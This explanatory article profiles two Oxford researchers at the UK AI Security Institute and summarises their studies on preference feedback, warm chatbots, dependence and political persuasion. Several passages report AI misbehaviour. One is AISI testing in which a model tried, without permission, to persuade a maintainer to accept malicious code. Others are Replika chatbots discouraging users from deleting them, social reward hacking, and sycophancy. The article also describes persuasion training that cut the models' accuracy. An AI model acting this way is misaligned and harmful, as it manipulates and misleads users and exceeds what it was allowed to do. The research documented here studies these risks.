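# Oxford Internet Institute doctoral researchers at the UK AI Security Institute

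## The researchers, their posts and the team they joined

Hannah Rose Kirk and Kobi Hackenburg are social data scientists who took research posts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, while doctoral students at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII). Both study large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Kirk researches whose preferences developers train these models to satisfy and how forming relationships with the models affects people. Hackenburg researches how, and how much, a conversation with a model can change someone's opinions and actions. Their AISI studies come from its Human Influence team, which runs experiments on people as well as tests on models.

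The OII is a University of Oxford department that uses social science methods to study the internet and related technologies. Its doctoral students work towards a DPhil, Oxford's name for the PhD. Kirk and Hackenburg both chose Social Data Science, which applies statistics and machine learning to questions about people and society.

The UK government launched AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, its purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Much of its work is testing the most capable models, often before their developers release them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make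 a company share a model and relies on the companies' goodwill.

### Kirk's path

Kirk came to AI from economics. Grand Union DTP's *Digital Social Science (2020 cohort)* lists a double first in economics from Cambridge (2018), a master's in economics and China studies from Peking University, and an MSc in social data science from the OII. In Oxford Sparks' *Hannah Rose Kirk*, Kirk recalls also working at a think tank in Beijing on eastern and western philosophical approaches to AI.

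Kirk began the doctorate in September 2021, at first building systems to detect online harms such as offensive memes and hate speech written with emoji. The work focused on training data, using methods such as active learning, in which the model picks which examples people should label next, and adversarial learning, in which people supply examples meant to fool the model. Kirk did similar work as a data scientist in the Online Safety Team of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. By the third year, the subject of the doctorate was detailed and diverse human feedback for aligning language models, and the motivating question was "who decides how AI systems behave", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Hannah Rose Kirk* profile. The earlier work raised a similar question, because somebody has to decide which memes count as offensive, and people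 disagree about that much as they disagree about what makes a good answer from a chatbot.

A later Oxford Internet Institute profile, from Kirk's fourth year, adds a second research topic, threats to human autonomy from AI's social and psychological capabilities. It lists Kirk as a research scientist at AISI. Kirk had also led PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of model answers, which by then had won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine learning conference.

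Kirk's joining date is not public, but it was most likely in 2024 or 2025, because the third-year profile lists a visiting position at New York University and no AISI job, while the fourth-year profile lists the AISI job. Kirk was still affiliated with AISI in June 2026, when *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which Kirk co-wrote, reported a contest between chatbots and skilled human persuaders. It is less clear whether Kirk has finished the doctorate, because the OII page still describes a fourth-year student, and that year ended in 2025.

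### Hackenburg's path

Hackenburg has a BA in political science from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and an MSc in politics and communication from the London School of Economics (LSE), and then took the OII's MSc in social data science in 2022–23. Hackenburg's thesis there tested political microtargeting, which means tailoring messages to each recipient's traits, using messages written by language models. The journal *PNAS* published it.

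Kobi Hackenburg began the doctorate in September 2023 on a Clarendon scholarship, a university-wide award. An early profile from the Oxford Internet Institute describes its subject as the influence of AI on the political public sphere, and mentions a part-time research assistantship in the same Turing team where Kirk had worked. The Oxford Internet Institute's newer profile, *Kobi Hackenburg*, gives a broader subject, the capability of AI systems to influence human attitudes, behaviour and cognition. It also lists Hackenburg as a member of the technical staff at AISI, under AISI's old name. Hackenburg's profile already named AISI in July 2024, so the move came within the first year of the doctorate.

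The latest account of Hackenburg's post is Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* (2026), an interview with Hackenburg as a finalist in an international science competition. It describes Hackenburg as leading AISI's research on AI persuasion while completing the doctorate and holding a visiting fellowship at the LSE Data Science Institute. The OII's profiles do not list a supervisor for either researcher.

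AISI deliberately recruits doctoral students. Its job advertisement *Research Assistant* (2026), for six-month contracts on the Human Influence team, is open to recent MSc graduates and early-stage PhD students, who can work full-time or part-time.

Kirk and Hackenburg hold jobs at AISI, which also funds outside research. In October 2024 it invited researchers in universities, companies and civil society to apply for up to £200,000 each for work on "systemic AI safety", and in April 2025 it announced 20 awards. An Oxford researcher with such a grant works on an AISI-funded project without joining AISI.

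### The Human Influence team

According to the advertisement, the team studies when, why and how the most advanced AI systems influence human attitudes and behaviour. Its topics include persuasion, manipulation, deception, advice-giving, sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), anthropomorphism (people's tendency to treat a model as human-like) and emotional relationships between people and AI.

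AISI has a separate Societal Impacts team. AISI's *Research Engineer* (2026), an advertisement for that team from the same month, lists its risk areas as AI that enables crime, undermines trust in information, harms psychological wellbeing or helps with malicious social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). The team's work overlaps with Human Influence's, since both study wellbeing and run studies in which people talk to AI. Roughly, Societal Impacts starts with a harm and looks for AI's part in it, while Human Influence starts with the conversation and measures its effect on the person.

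Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined AISI as a research director. The June 2026 paper on expert persuaders lists Summerfield under both affiliations and as the last author, a position that in much of science marks the senior researcher.

Anna Gausen, a member of the team, divided the team's subject into three capabilities in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), a talk to other safety researchers. She defines deception as deliberately and strategically misinforming a user, and persuasion as directly convincing a user to believe or do something. Relationship-seeking means producing outputs that encourage the user to treat the model as a social partner, for example by mirroring the user's emotions. The three often occur together, since a model could use its rapport with someone to persuade them more effectively.

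Gausen credits Kirk with leading the month-long trial of relationships with AI, and Hackenburg is the first author of the June 2026 paper, but the deception research is a team result. About 16,000 people played social deduction games in which they had an incentive to keep a secret from their conversation partner if that partner was an AI. The AI systems were better than humans at getting the secret out of them. In June 2026 the team also released RealityTest, which needs no participants. It is a set of tests in five languages that check whether an AI system admits to being an AI when a user asks.

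In December 2026 the team summarised its first two years of work in AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). The team asks "what can AI get people to do?", whereas much AI safety research is about what a model can do. The summary covers dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. A year earlier, Gausen had given a figure of nearly 100,000 in a talk, and the three projects in that talk add up to about 96,500. The later, lower total must either be counted differently or be a cautious minimum. On either count, most of the participants come from one study of political persuasion, which had 76,977 and which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. The team therefore has much more evidence on persuasion than on deception or relationships.

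The summary also records new evidence of misuse since the *Science* study. When that study came out, AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* noted little evidence that anyone was using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale. A year later, the team cited reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers, extremist groups using it to expand recruitment, and influence operations using it to produce content in many languages. The team also cited AISI's own testing, in which a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. These cases show attempts to influence people with AI, including one by a model acting without permission. The team points out that they don't measure how well such attempts work, and uses experiments to study that.

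### Why a government body experiments on people

Most AI testing needs no human subjects. To find out whether a model can write working code, a tester runs the code. Gausen describes five ways to test for influence, in rising order of cost and complexity:

- Refusal benchmarks check whether a model declines when someone asks it to manipulate a user.
- Automated conversations pit the model against a simulated user over several turns.
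- Red teaming has experts try to draw out bad behaviour.
- Usage monitoring looks through the logs of real conversations after release.
- Randomised controlled trials put real people in front of the model under controlled conditions.

The first two are the most common because testers can run them cheaply and often. Gausen objects that they mainly cover the model's side of the exchange. They can show that a reply contains a persuasive argument, but whether it persuades depends on the reader, the reader's existing beliefs, and the length and setting of the conversation. The team therefore prefers trials, which Gausen calls the gold standard for measuring effects on human behaviour and psychology.

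A randomised controlled trial assigns people to conditions by chance. Suppose 200 people rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agree that their town should close its high street to cars. Half are randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for closure. The other 100, the control group, talk to a chatbot about gardening. Both groups average 50 before the conversations. Afterwards, the first group averages 58 and the control group 51.

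The persuasive effect is 58 − 51 = 7 percentage points, or 7 units on a scale from 0 to 100. The first group's rise of 8 points would overstate the effect, because the control group rose by a point without any persuasion. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the first group should not contain more cyclists, or more people already wavering, except by luck. This lets a researcher attribute the gap to the conversation. AISI's persuasion studies measure attitudes by comparing average opinion after the conversation with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

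Effects on actions can also be measured in percentage points. If 10 of the 100 people in the control group later sign a petition for closure, and 14 of the other 100 do, the effect is 4 percentage points. It is also a 40% increase, which sounds far larger, so it matters which figure a claim uses. With groups this small, luck alone could easily produce this gap. Real persuasive effects are often about this size, and Hackenburg says this is why telling one AI system from another takes far larger samples than experiments normally use.

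Besides costing money, trials are limited because they measure what happens in conversations that a researcher has arranged. AISI acknowledges that people might not choose to have such conversations in ordinary life.

### What two affiliations mean

The June 2026 paper lists Hackenburg under both Oxford and AISI, with an OII email address for correspondence. The arrangement means that research done in government is published as ordinary academic work. AISI offers its staff the chance to publish and to collaborate with outside researchers, and the persuasion studies have co-authors at the LSE and Stanford. The researchers preregistered the four experiments in the June paper, putting their hypotheses and planned analysis on record before they collected the data, which makes it harder to search for a flattering result afterwards.

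Their funding is harder to trace from a byline. Hackenburg's scholarship comes from Oxford, and Kirk belonged to the Grand Union partnership, a doctoral training scheme with funding from the UK's Economic and Social Research Council. AISI offers team members large computing budgets and the means to run large trials. A doctoral student without such an employer probably could not have run an experiment on 76,977 people.

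Neither researcher's job at AISI involves selling a model, and the institute promises staff freedom from "product pressure". But they are not fully independent of the industry. Kirk has collaborated on projects at Google, OpenAI and Meta, and Hackenburg describes the AISI research as done in collaboration with leading AI companies. The institute needs those companies' goodwill, so it has some reason not to embarrass them.

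What the two have published shows little sign of this. Hackenburg argues that a model's persuasiveness depends largely on its instructions and on post-training (further training that shapes how an already trained model behaves), and that developers are therefore partly responsible for it. Some of the work also uses open models, which researchers can download and retrain without asking anyone. Hackenburg releases data and code so that others can contest the results. This is probably a better safeguard than either affiliation, but it does not help with studies that AISI might choose not to run.

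## Kirk on human preferences, personalisation and relationships with AI

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with preference feedback. The chatbot writes several answers to the same prompt, and people score them or pick the best. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these ratings, then adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the ratings.

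If most raters prefer an answer about euthanasia that only lists the arguments to one that takes a side, the chatbot learns to give lists to everyone, including users who would have preferred the other answer. It therefore matters who the raters are. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Personalisation within bounds* that developers typically relied on fewer than 100 crowdworkers, mostly in the United States. In one OpenAI project, five contractors supplied half of the data, and in an Anthropic project, about 20 workers supplied 80%. Kirk and colleagues called this the "tyranny of the crowdworker".

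### PRISM

Kirk responded by collecting ratings from a much wider group and recording who each rater was. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The UK and US samples roughly matched each country's census. Elsewhere, the researchers ran 33 separate national studies so that no region would dominate.

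Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. They then had six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants' earlier scores would not influence their later ones. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation.

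In the survey, nearly everyone wanted models to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. People disagreed far more about whether a model should reflect their values. Answers to that question averaged 54 and were spread across the whole scale.

Groups differed somewhat in what they talked about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But only 11% of the links the researchers tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, and people from very different backgrounds often asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked some version of "Does God exist?" Even people who asked the same question disagreed about which answers were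 good.

The models' ranking also depended on who rated them. Llama-7b fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7b rose seven places among those in Africa. I would not read much into any single shift, because rankings based on 100 people were very noisy and all of these models are long out of date.

In a simulation, Kirk and colleagues had random panels of participants choose one model for everybody, then checked how well the choice suited the rest. Smaller panels more often made a poor choice. A panel of 100 white Americans did at least as well for the US population overall as a representative panel of 100, but left non-white people worse off. Even the best model for Americans was a person's first choice only 45% of the time when it competed with three others, where chance alone would give 25%.

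PRISM also raised the problem that ratings record what people like at the time, which may not be what is good for them. Adding more raters cannot solve this. Participants gave lower scores to answers containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." The researchers noted that some people want human-like models despite evidence that such models can harm them. Kirk's later work on relationships with AI begins with this problem.

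### The case for personalisation, and its limits

If no single model suits everyone, a developer could adapt the model to each user. Kirk and three Oxford colleagues had proposed this in the 2023 paper, before PRISM, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their article on it in April 2024. They used "personalisation" to mean that a model learns from one user's feedback. It could learn the user's values, the style of answer they prefer, or facts about them. Kirk and her colleagues argued that developers were already accidentally personalising models to a few crowdworkers, and that doing it deliberately would at least let more people take part.

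Many of the benefits they listed come with a matching risk. A model that serves someone's needs better is also easier to become dependent on. More empathetic language makes it easier to mistake the model for a person. A model that shares its user's values gives the user more control, but it can also reinforce the user's biases and, across millions of users, divide a society further. Personalisation might also make a model more persuasive, a possibility Hackenburg has tested directly.

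They proposed limits at three levels. Governments or international bodies would set rules that nobody could switch off, companies could add their own restrictions, and users would adjust the model within those limits. For instance, a user might ask for blunt answers, while the company rules out sexual role-play and the law forbids help with making weapons.

This works best when someone can judge an answer on its own. It works less well for dependence, because every message in a long relationship might be acceptable, and any harm would come from months of messages.

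### Socioaffective alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and its methods mostly treat those wants as fixed in advance. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argued that this assumption fails when a person has a continuing relationship with a model, because the model can change both what the person wants and how they judge its answers.

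Socioaffective alignment means aligning a model with human goals while accounting for how the model and its user influence each other. Suppose a writer asks a chatbot for honest criticism but mostly gets praise. After six months, the writer has come to enjoy the praise and rates honest answers lower. The ratings now accurately reflect the writer's preferences, but the chatbot helped create them.

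The authors called the main danger "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to clean up more mess. In the social version, a model uses social cues to get longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. Nobody has to intend this, since training models to win approval can be enough to produce flattery. The authors also cited Replika, a companion app whose chatbots had tried to dissuade users from deleting it.

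They described three conflicts that a user may face: between what they want now and what will benefit them later, between making their own choices and letting the AI shape them, and between time with an AI companion and time with other people. These conflicts are hard to test for. Friends and teachers also change what we want, and we rarely call that manipulation. The researchers accepted that legitimate changes in preference are difficult to separate from undue influence, and did not offer a way to do it.

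They did make the testable prediction that a model which remembers its user should feel more familiar and harder to replace, and so more like a partner in a relationship. They also pointed out that most of the existing evidence, including PRISM, came from single sessions.

### How a steering vector changes a model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied relationships with AI over time in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector to raise or lower a chatbot's warmth by exact amounts.

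A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a series of layers that each change it. A steering vector is another list of the same length. At one layer, the researchers add it to the activations:

h → h + λv

Here h is the list of activations, v is the steering vector, and λ (lambda) sets the dose. The real lists hold thousands of numbers, but suppose each had only two, with h = (2, 5) and v = (1, −2). At λ = 0.5 the model would continue from (2.5, 4), and at λ = −1 it would continue from (1, 7). At λ = 0 nothing changes. The researchers applied the vector at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta.

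To find v, they had language models write thousands of conversations with paired replies. One reply was relationship-seeking: it might joke, show emotion or claim lived experience. The other was formal and detached. A training procedure then adjusted v to make this quantity large (leaving out a scaling constant):

d × [log(warm ratio) − log(cold ratio)]

The warm ratio is the probability of the warm reply with steering divided by its probability without steering, and the cold ratio is the equivalent for the cold reply. The value of d is +1 when the procedure adds the vector v and −1 when it subtracts it. If adding v doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, the result is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. If subtracting v does the reverse, the minus sign makes the result 1.39 again. The procedure therefore favours a vector that works in both directions.

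Instructing a model to be friendly would have been simpler, but participants could have overridden the instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. In a separate study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking, but no less coherent, as λ increased.

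Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to +1, but the warmer versions were still more sycophantic, so its results don't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

### The four-week trial

The main trial ran between April and June 2025 with a sample of 2,028 UK adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to either emotional or political conversations, and to a model with or without memory of earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

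The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) with those who had a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0). Every outcome is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Model is engaging | +7.4 |
| Model is likeable | +5.4 |
| Model is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
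| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Model is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

The engagement figure is an average over the month, and the gap narrowed during that time. In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI, but by the twentieth the lead was 4 points. People tired of the relationship-seeking models and came to like the relationship-avoiding ones more, at similar speeds. If both trends had continued in a straight line after the trial ended, the gap would have closed in a little over two weeks.

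Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by about 2 points a week across all versions of the model, and faster for the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", a pattern psychologists know from research on addiction. Growing attachment can be healthy even as the novelty wears off, as in a long marriage. But participants felt less understood by the model over the month, and this decline was faster with the warmer models.

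As warmth increased, engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked around λ = 0.5, and people liked the model less at λ = 1. The researchers had another AI score 100 commercial models on this scale. The median model released in 2025 scored λ = 0.28, slightly closer to the peak than to the unsteered Llama.

When the study ended, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% chose to say goodbye. This is a useful check on what people said they felt, because it measures what they did. The result is mixed because, averaged across doses, people with relationship-seeking models were no more likely to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding ones. This is partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, and some may have done so out of politeness.

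The trial found no discernible gain in psychosocial health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into two scores, one for emotional and one for social health. Relationship-seeking AI changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a very small average effect over a month. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm model, but this effect shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

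Memory had no detectable effect on most measures, which counts against the prediction in the 2025 paper. Participants clearly noticed when the model remembered them, but this did not make them like it more or feel sadder at parting. It did make the model seem slightly more like a friend, and AI in general slightly more conscious. Memory may have added little because warmth already feels personal. Even when the models had no memory, participants rated the relationship-seeking ones 13 points higher for seeming to remember them.

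The shift in beliefs about consciousness may matter most outside the study. A month with a warm model moved participants' answers about whether AI in general is conscious by 5 points, although most still thought that it was not really conscious. A single session had no detectable effect.

### A number needed to harm of 23

Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each participant's liking (how engaging and likeable they found the model) and wanting (sadness at parting) rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treated as a sign that dependence might be forming.

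They then borrowed a measure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm. It is the number of people who must be exposed to a risk for one more person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group)

For every 23 people given relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding AI, about one extra person showed the pattern, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with relationship-seeking models showed it, compared with about 21% of people with relationship-avoiding ones. Between emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model and political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one, the difference was about 9 points, or one extra case for every 11 people.

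"Harm" is a strong word for what the researchers counted. Their main analysis used only the direction of each trend, so someone who liked the model slightly less and felt slightly sadder each Friday would count as harmed. Sadness was measured with a single survey question. The evidence for the 4-point difference is moderate, because a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 40 if warmth made no difference.

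### Does this amount to dependence?

The comparison between warm and cold models is the strongest part of the trial because the researchers randomly assigned people to the models. The number needed to harm and every figure in the table come from this comparison. The comparison between one session and a month of sessions is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. People in the month-long study were twice as likely to say goodbye, but those who signed up for a month of daily chats may have been keener on AI to begin with.

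It is also unclear how far the results apply to ordinary users. Llama-3.1-70B was far smaller than the best models of its time, and a more capable companion might have stronger effects. The researchers recruited participants from the general population and paid them to talk on a schedule, about topics from a menu. People who seek out a companion because they are lonely could respond quite differently, for better or worse. This group is sizeable, since a third of the participants had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, far more often through general-purpose chatbots than companion apps.

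Several reviews of the wider research give reasons to avoid the words "addiction" and "attachment". According to *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder. Replika users reacted with grief and anger after the company removed erotic role-play. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal but adds that they may not be clinically diagnosable.

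Measurement is another problem. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, researchers often adapt their scales from work on social media or smartphone addiction, and some scales may confuse emotional dependence with ordinary practical use. The trial's measure of reliance is open to the same objection because it combined wishing to talk to the AI about problems with having used information it provided, and the latter could include ordinary uses such as looking up a recipe.

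Attachment, as psychologists strictly define it for human relationships, also requires more than sadness at parting. *Human-AI attachment* sets out the classic criteria: a person seeks out the other when upset, finds comfort and safety there, and is distressed by separation. The trial measured distress directly, but its conversations were scheduled, so it could not observe whether people would turn to the model when upset. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* records that other scholars accept that AI may do some of what a close relationship does, but argue that it lacks reciprocity, mutual obligation and sacrifice.

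I think these objections defeat the claim that the trial shows addiction, but Kirk and colleagues do not make that claim. They describe "early signals" and say their findings fit displacement, in which AI use crowds out better activities, more closely than severe dependence. Displacement is still a hypothesis, because the trial did not directly measure what participants gave up to talk to the model. The trial supports the narrower claim that a month with a warmer model made people somewhat sadder to stop and somewhat keener on AI companionship, without making them measurably healthier.

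Longer studies could settle more of this, but they are still rare. In September 2026, *AI Companions* (Hancock, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a report from a Stanford workshop co-organised with Anthropic, still treated the net effect of companions on people and society as an open question. Kirk and colleagues first posted the trial as a preprint on 1 December 2025, and it appears to remain one.

The finding about fading appeal holds whether or not anyone became dependent. A developer who collects preference ratings after one conversation will overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm model a month later. Training on those ratings could make models warmer than long-term users would choose.

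In weekly tasks, the same participants also talked with the model about moral dilemmas or about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The results, which the researchers plan to publish separately, could show whether people are more easily persuaded by a model they have grown attached to.

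## Hackenburg on what makes a chatbot change minds

Political campaigns have long sent different messages to different groups of voters. With a language model, a campaign could write a different message for every voter. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* gives the example of a 28-year-old non-religious liberal graduate and a 61-year-old religious conservative who never went to college. Each would receive arguments aimed at their own values and vulnerabilities. Much of the fear of this kind of targeting comes from widely publicised claims that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica microtargeted voters before the 2016 EU referendum and US presidential election.

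### Two early results

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether GPT-4 was more persuasive when it tailored political messages to individuals. They built a web application that added each participant's demographic and political details to the model's instructions, and the model then wrote a message for that person in real time. In a preregistered randomised controlled trial with 8,587 people and four political issues, the tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. In comments to the University of Oxford (2024), Hackenburg suggested one reason was that even the best models could not always reproduce the range of opinion within narrow demographic groups. A model that misjudges the views of a group, such as 28-year-old liberal graduates, will not tailor messages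 to its members very well.

A second fear was that larger models would be far more persuasive. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages on 10 US policy issues. The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 US adults to read a model's message, a human's message or no message before giving their opinion. *PNAS* published the work in 2025.

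A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), or about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase. On this trend, going from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters adds only as much as going from 7 billion to 70 billion. The leading commercial models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than an open model with 7 billion parameters.

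Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent text, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. The best models already did all three perfectly, which suggested that single messages were nearly as persuasive as they could be.

But participants in both experiments read only one message, and nobody had trained the models to persuade. A chatbot can hold a conversation, and a company or campaign could train it to persuade.

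### The *Science* experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested both possibilities in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*. The paper covers three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

On a scale from 0 to 100, each participant rated their agreement with three statements about an issue. They then talked with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the same statements again. Conversations could last two to ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' average final opinion and the control group's.

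Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the model, its post-training, the rhetorical strategy in its instructions, and whether it had information about the participant. Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. The table gives the main results.

| Lever | Comparison | Change in persuasive effect (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Talking with GPT-4o rather than reading its message | +2.9 |
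| Model scale | Ten times the computing power in initial training | +1.6 |
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 rather than August 2024 | +3.5 |
| Persuasion post-training, open models | With a persuasion reward model rather than without | +2.3 |
| Persuasion post-training, commercial models | With a persuasion reward model rather than without | +0.6 |
| Prompting | "Use facts and evidence" rather than just "be persuasive" | +2.3 |
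| Personalisation | With information about the participant rather than without | +0.4 |

GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a static message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The earlier ceiling for single messages therefore did not extend to conversation.

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same post-training on ordinary conversations. The larger models were reliably more persuasive. The researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, whose developers use different and undisclosed post-training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, both of which are probably much larger.

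The best models in the study had a persuasive effect of about 10.6 points. The trend predicts a gain of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, so a successor trained with 100 times as much would gain about 3.2 points. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 added 3.5 points at the same estimated scale. Matching that through scale alone would take about 2.2 tenfold increases, or roughly 160 times the computing power.

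This example probably overstates what post-training usually adds, because 3.5 points was the largest such gain in the study. The hundredfold figure also extends the trend well beyond any model the researchers tested. Even so, scale cannot explain a gap that large between two versions of the same model.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier persuasive conversations to train a reward model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion, rather than how highly people will rate it. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one predicted to shift opinion most.

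This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This matters for misuse because many models of this size can run on a laptop, outside the safeguards that companies put on their own products. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their drafts were more alike and gave the reward model less variety to choose from. The researchers also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but found no significant gain.

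### The information-density account

Hackenburg and colleagues took most of their rhetorical strategies from research on how people persuade each other. These included deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out someone's views before arguing, and moral reframing, in which the persuader appeals to the listener's own values. Both did worse than a bare instruction to be persuasive. An instruction to provide facts and evidence did best, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the bare instruction.

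Hackenburg and colleagues explain much of this by information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information instruction, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across all conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects.

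The evidence that making more claims makes a chatbot more persuasive is substantial but indirect. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts could also change a model's tone or apparent confidence. With the reward model, the open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points of the increase in persuasion, which was 2.3 points. Most of the increase probably came from something else, such as which claims the chatbot chose or how it presented them.

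Newer models fit the account less well. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same information instruction to seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. Overall, it was no more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. In the second experiment, after allowing for the control group, GPT-5 changed the stance of 20% of people with the plain instruction and 11% with the information instruction. The information instruction raised the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 by about 3 percentage points each.

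The instruction made the models cite more sources and numbers, but conversations containing more of these did not shift opinion more. Chen and colleagues tested only two issues, the minimum wage and college fees for immigrants without legal status, so their results may not hold as widely as those from 707 issues. But GPT-4.1 had also become less persuasive with the information instruction in their first experiment. Information density therefore seems to track persuasiveness well in many models up to early 2025, but less reliably in their successors.

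### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its scores agreed well with professional fact-checkers' scores, but the fact-checkers reviewed only 198 messages, all from the older GPT-4o.

The methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when given the information instruction, compared with 78% when given other instructions. The update that made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive also cut its share of accurate claims by 12.5 points.

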